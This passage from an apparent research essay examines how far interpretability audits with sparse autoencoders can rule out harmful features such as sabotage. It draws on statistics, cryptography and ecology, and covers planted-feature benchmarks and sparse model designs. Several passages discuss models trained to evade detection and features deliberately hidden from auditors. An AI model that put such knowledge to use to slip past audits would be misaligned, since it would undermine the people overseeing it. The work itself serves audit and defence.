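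An auditor who took all this advice would write that they found no feature for sabotage in five SAEs trained on a billion tokens of coding sessions, rather than that the model has none. They would add that they assumed, without testing it, that the model represents sabotage as one direction and uses it at least once in a million tokens. They could also say what would prove them wrong, such as an act of sabotage during which no atom they had labelled suspicious was active.

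Stating the assumptions lets a reader decide how far to believe them, but it doesn't reduce the number of harmful features the audit misses. Lin and Liu accept that such statements could become boilerplate. An auditor searching for harmful features has less need of them, at least until there is a finding to report, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work that only generates hypotheses.

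### Reporting a range instead of an answer

Suppose 900 out of 1,000 people answer a survey and 360 of them say yes. If we assume the other 100 would say yes at the same rate, the figure for all 1,000 is 40%. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 36% to 46%. Surveying more people won't narrow this range if a tenth of them still don't answer.

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) calls a quantity partially identified when data and assumptions narrow it to a range but not to a single number. He argues that researchers should report the range, because the assumptions needed to get a single number are often hard to believe. For example, he thinks the assumption that data are missing at random is rarely credible outside an ideal experiment. His "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible.

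In a feature audit, the missing answers might be tokens that the SAE reconstructs badly. Suppose it reconstructs 97% of the sampled tokens well, and we trust the auditor's reading that no harmful feature is active on any of them. The share of sampled tokens with a harmful feature active is then between 0 and 3%. An exclusion auditor needs that share to be zero, and can conclude that it is only by assuming that the badly reconstructed tokens are like the rest. That assumption is hard to believe, because an SAE is likely to reconstruct inputs with rare features badly.

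Ranges based on weak assumptions are often too wide to be useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran considered using such ranges for surveys in 1953 but rejected them as too conservative, and similar ranges for the effect of a treatment often include zero. Economists therefore add assumptions gradually. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends starting with the data alone and reporting how much each added assumption narrows the range.

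We can do this for the earlier example, in which 10% of models have the harmful feature and 95% of harmless models get a clean result. The audit misses the feature 1% of the time if the theorem's assumptions hold. To be safe, suppose it always misses the feature if they fail.

| How often the assumptions hold in harmful models | Highest probability of a harmful feature after a clean result |
|---|---|
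| Possibly never | 10.5% |
| At least 50% of the time | 5.6% |
| At least 70% of the time | 3.5% |
| At least 90% of the time | 1.3% |
| Always | 0.1% |

The first figure is slightly above 10% because false alarms remove a few harmless models from those with clean results. A developer and a regulator who disagree about the theorem could both use this table, which is an advantage over a report that gives only the last row.

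Manski also points out that people can make decisions without settling on one theory. One rule he favours is minimax regret, which means choosing the action whose worst shortfall from the best possible action is smallest. If releasing a harmful model is 99 times as bad as holding back a harmless one, the worst regret is 99 for releasing and 1 for holding back, so under this rule a developer with no idea how likely the model is to be harmful should hold back. If the developer can release the model to a fraction of users, and both kinds of loss are proportional to the fraction affected, it should release the model to 1% of them, with a worst regret of 0.99. The 1% figure doesn't apply to a model that could do all its damage through a single user.

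### How badly would the assumption have to fail?

An auditor can start with the conclusion and ask how badly an assumption would have to fail to overturn it. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed a way of doing this for studies in which researchers can't assign treatments at random. They can match people who look alike in the records, but people in a matched pair may still differ in some hidden way that made one more likely to get the treatment. Rosenbaum's Γ (gamma) is the largest factor by which hidden differences could change the odds of treatment within a pair. Researchers start at Γ = 1, which means no hidden bias, and raise Γ until their conclusion no longer holds.

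*Complex Discontinuity Designs Using Covariates* (2020) applies this to schools in Chile, where making pupils repeat a grade seemed to reduce their chance of repeating another later. The result remained statistically significant up to Γ = 1.34, so a modest hidden difference between the pupils could explain it. A much larger hidden difference would be needed to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. In 1959, Cornfield and colleagues observed that if smokers have nine times the risk of other people, and some hidden trait is the real cause, that trait must be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody could suggest a plausible trait like that.

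For the audit in the table, if the developer requires a probability below 1%, it ought to change its decision once the assumptions fail in about 7.7% of harmful models, or one in 13. For a less dangerous kind of feature, with a threshold of 5%, the limit is 44%. A clean result might therefore be good enough for the less dangerous feature even if nobody can test the assumptions, because they would only need to hold slightly more often than not. With the 1% threshold, the developer would need a lot of confidence in the theory to rule out a failure in one harmful model out of 13.

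Rosenbaum describes this kind of analysis as a way to find how much hidden bias would make it plausible that there was no effect. It doesn't measure how much bias there is. *A Pilot Design for Observational Studies* (2019) suggests picturing Γ as the strength of a hidden adversary who shifts people between treatments to distort the result. In medicine the adversary is imaginary, but in an audit somebody may have deliberately hidden a feature from the auditor, or training may have rewarded the model for evading detection. A failure rate that would be surprising as an accident might then be quite likely.

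### Why cryptographers trust what they can't prove

Nobody has proved that factoring large numbers is hard, yet much encryption has depended on the assumption that it is. In 1977, the inventors of the RSA encryption system published a message that anyone could decode by factoring a 129-digit number, and offered $100 for the solution. Volunteers factored the number in 1994, and by 2020 researchers had factored one with 250 digits. Keys now usually use numbers with 617 digits. People trust the assumption because many capable attackers with a lot to gain have tried to refute it in public and have made only gradual progress.

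Trust based on years of public study can be misplaced. SIKE, a cryptographic scheme meant to resist quantum computers, relied on a problem that had survived about ten years of such study. In 2022, Castryck and Decru broke the scheme in about an hour on a single processor core. But everyone could verify the attack, and it came while the US standards agency was still evaluating SIKE.

Audits have no such record, and it would be hard to build one. Anyone can check a factorization by multiplying the factors, but when an SAE misses a harmful feature, people may not find out until the model does damage, if they ever do. The absence of reported failures is therefore weaker evidence for an auditor than for a cryptographer. Factoring is also the same problem for everybody, so each failed attack supports every system that relies on it. An assumption about a model's features may hold for one model and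 fail for its successor, which may be released a few months later. Outsiders also usually can't examine a production model's activations.

Auditors could still set up something similar, with one group building models that have a harmful feature and violate the theorem's assumptions while passing every available check, and another group trying to find the feature. If the builders kept succeeding, the auditors would learn that clean results mean little for models designed to evade the audit. If good builders failed for years, across many kinds of model, this would support the assumptions for harmful models, which evidence from ordinary models can't do.

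### Counting how many planted features turn up

A less adversarial version is to plant features and measure recall, the share of them that a method finds. Subtracting recall from one gives the miss rate that an exclusion auditor needs, without relying on any theorem.

Measuring the miss rate precisely takes many models. In the running example, the miss rate has to be below about 8.6% for a clean result to bring the probability of a harmful feature under 1%. To be 95% confident of this, an auditor would have to find the planted feature in 34 models without a miss. *AuditBench* has 56 models, but they have only 14 different behaviours between them, and a tool that finds a behaviour in one model will tend to find it in others. If we count each behaviour once, even a perfect score would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 19%.

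The greater doubt is whether natural features are as easy to find as planted ones. Software engineers have faced the same problem since the 1970s, when Harlan Mills suggested planting bugs in a program to estimate how many real ones the testers had missed. If testers find 80 of 100 planted bugs and 40 real ones, they have presumably found about 80% of the real bugs, which leaves about ten. The estimate works only if the planted bugs are as hard to find as the real ones, and people tend to plant the kinds of bugs they can think of.

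Planted features may also be too easy to find for other reasons. Researchers usually create them with a short burst of training on one subject. Minder and colleagues showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that comparing a model's activations before and after such training can reveal what the training was about, even on unrelated text. SAEs also mostly recover common features. Overall recall could be 90% even if recall for rare features is zero, so auditors should report recall separately by feature frequency.

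An auditor can use Rosenbaum's approach to calculate how wrong the assumption would have to be to change a decision. Suppose an audit misses 2% of planted features. The developer's decision to release the model then stands unless the odds of missing a real harmful feature are more than 4.6 times the odds of missing a planted one. It would be optimistic to assume that the odds differ by less than this. In *AuditBench*, agents that could only chat with the model missed one planted behaviour in 4 of 64 runs and another in 15 of 16, so the odds of a miss differed by a factor of 225 between two behaviours that the same researchers had planted.

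Auditors can reduce this doubt by planting features in many different ways and giving the most weight to the ones that are hardest to find. They could also use problems that arose naturally and came to light by other means. When users report that a model misbehaves, the auditor can check whether the earlier audit showed any sign of it. These problems are still a biased sample, because they all had symptoms that somebody noticed.

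A search auditor can also use the same measurements to choose between two tools. They only need to know which tool finds more, and the one that finds more planted features may also find more natural ones, even if it finds a different percentage of each.

### Estimating what every dictionary missed

To estimate the number of fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them and put them back. If 70% of a later catch have marks, the first catch presumably contained about 70% of the fish. An auditor can treat two dictionaries as two catches. Suppose each contains 1,000 relevant features, meaning ones that bear on the harm in question, and they share 700. The estimated total is

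1,000 × 1,000 / 700 ≈ 1,429.

The dictionaries contain 1,300 different features between them, so about 129 are in neither. Each dictionary misses 30% of the features, so if they miss them independently, 9% are missing from both.

But two dictionaries are unlikely to miss features independently. SAEs trained on the same activations favour the same common features, and a feature that is too rare for one is probably too rare for the other. The same overlap is therefore compatible with very different models:

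| Features in the model, and each dictionary's chance of finding them | Found by each | Shared | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,429 with a 70% chance | 1,000 | 700 | 129 |
| 1,000 with an 83.2% chance and 4,000 with a 4.2% chance | 1,000 | 700 | 3,700 |
| 1,429 with a 70% chance and 10,000 with no chance | 1,000 | 700 | 10,129 |

In general, if a feature has the same chance p of being in each dictionary, and N is the true number of features, the formula gives roughly

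N × (average of p)² / (average of p²).

The average of p² is never smaller than the square of the average of p, so shared blind spots can only make the estimate too low. The ecologist Anne Chao showed in the 1980s that such calculations still give a lower bound when some animals are harder to catch than others. For the two dictionaries, her bound is also 129.

Errors in the lists can instead inflate the estimate. If 100 of the unshared atoms in each dictionary don't correspond to any real feature, each dictionary contains 900 real ones, and the estimate falls to 1,157, with 57 unseen. So an auditor should confirm that atoms are real before counting them, and should not count atoms as different features when they differ only because one SAE split a feature that the other kept whole.

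An auditor with more than two SAEs can estimate how many new atoms another would contain, using a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The chance that the next specimen belongs to a new species is roughly the share of specimens so far whose species has been seen only once. In the nine SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained on Pythia, about 35% of the atoms in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others, so we should expect about a third of the atoms in a tenth SAE to be new. Either the nine SAEs together are far from complete, or many of their atoms are artefacts of training.

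Predicting what the next sample will contain is much easier than estimating everything that remains. In *How Many Words Did Shakespeare Know?* (1976), Efron and Thisted studied the 31,534 different words in Shakespeare's known works, of which 14,376 appear only once. They estimated that an equally large body of newly discovered work by him would contain about 11,430 new words. They could give only a lower limit, about 35,000, for the total number of words he knew but didn't use.

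A lower limit can show only that a list is incomplete, so an exclusion auditor can use overlap mainly to disprove claims of completeness. The difference between the first two rows of the table also matters. If each unseen feature has a one in a thousand chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 12% with 129 unseen features and nearly 98% with 3,700. A search auditor can use the same estimate to decide whether training another SAE is likely to produce new leads.

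### Building a model that meets the assumption

All the remedies so far work with the model as it is. A developer could instead train a model so that an auditor has to assume less about it.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried one version of this in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025). They trained small language models with most weights forced to zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which the researchers hoped would discourage the model from spreading one concept over many neurons. They tested the models on simple Python tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without ruining its performance. What remained was about 16 times smaller than the equivalent part of an ordinary model that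 predicted text equally well.

An auditor can confirm that a model's weights are sparse by counting the nonzero ones, but sparse weights don't guarantee that each neuron represents one thing or that the model has no superposition. Gao and colleagues also explained how their sparse models do particular tasks, not everything the models do. These models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers did not know how to make them much larger while keeping them interpretable.

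Another design imposes the SAE's assumption on the model. In *Codebook Features* (2023), Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman replaced a network's activations with sums of a few vectors from a fixed list, and trained the network to work with these sums. They reported only a modest loss of performance, in models much smaller than today's. Activations in such a layer must be sparse sums of known directions, and there is no reconstruction error because the rest of the network receives the sum itself.

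This would help an exclusion auditor more than the other remedies. If every route through the network had such a layer, the auditor would have the complete list of directions without needing a recovery theorem. A direction that responds only to a secret phrase would be on the list even if no sampled text had activated it. The auditor would still have to recognise what the direction was for without any examples, perhaps by working out from the weights what would activate it and what it would do.

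The model could also represent a harmful concept as a combination of directions. With 10,000 directions and eight active at a time, there are about 2 × 10²⁷ combinations, so an auditor could learn as little about the model's plans from a complete list of directions as a reader could learn about a book from the alphabet. Designers would have to discourage such combinations as well, and an auditor would need a way to tell whether they had succeeded.

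None of this helps with a model already trained in the usual way. Gao and colleagues have experimented with training a sparse model to imitate an ordinary one, so that researchers could study the sparse model instead. But an auditor would then have to show that the sparse model reproduces everything relevant in the original, including its behavior on inputs nobody has sampled.
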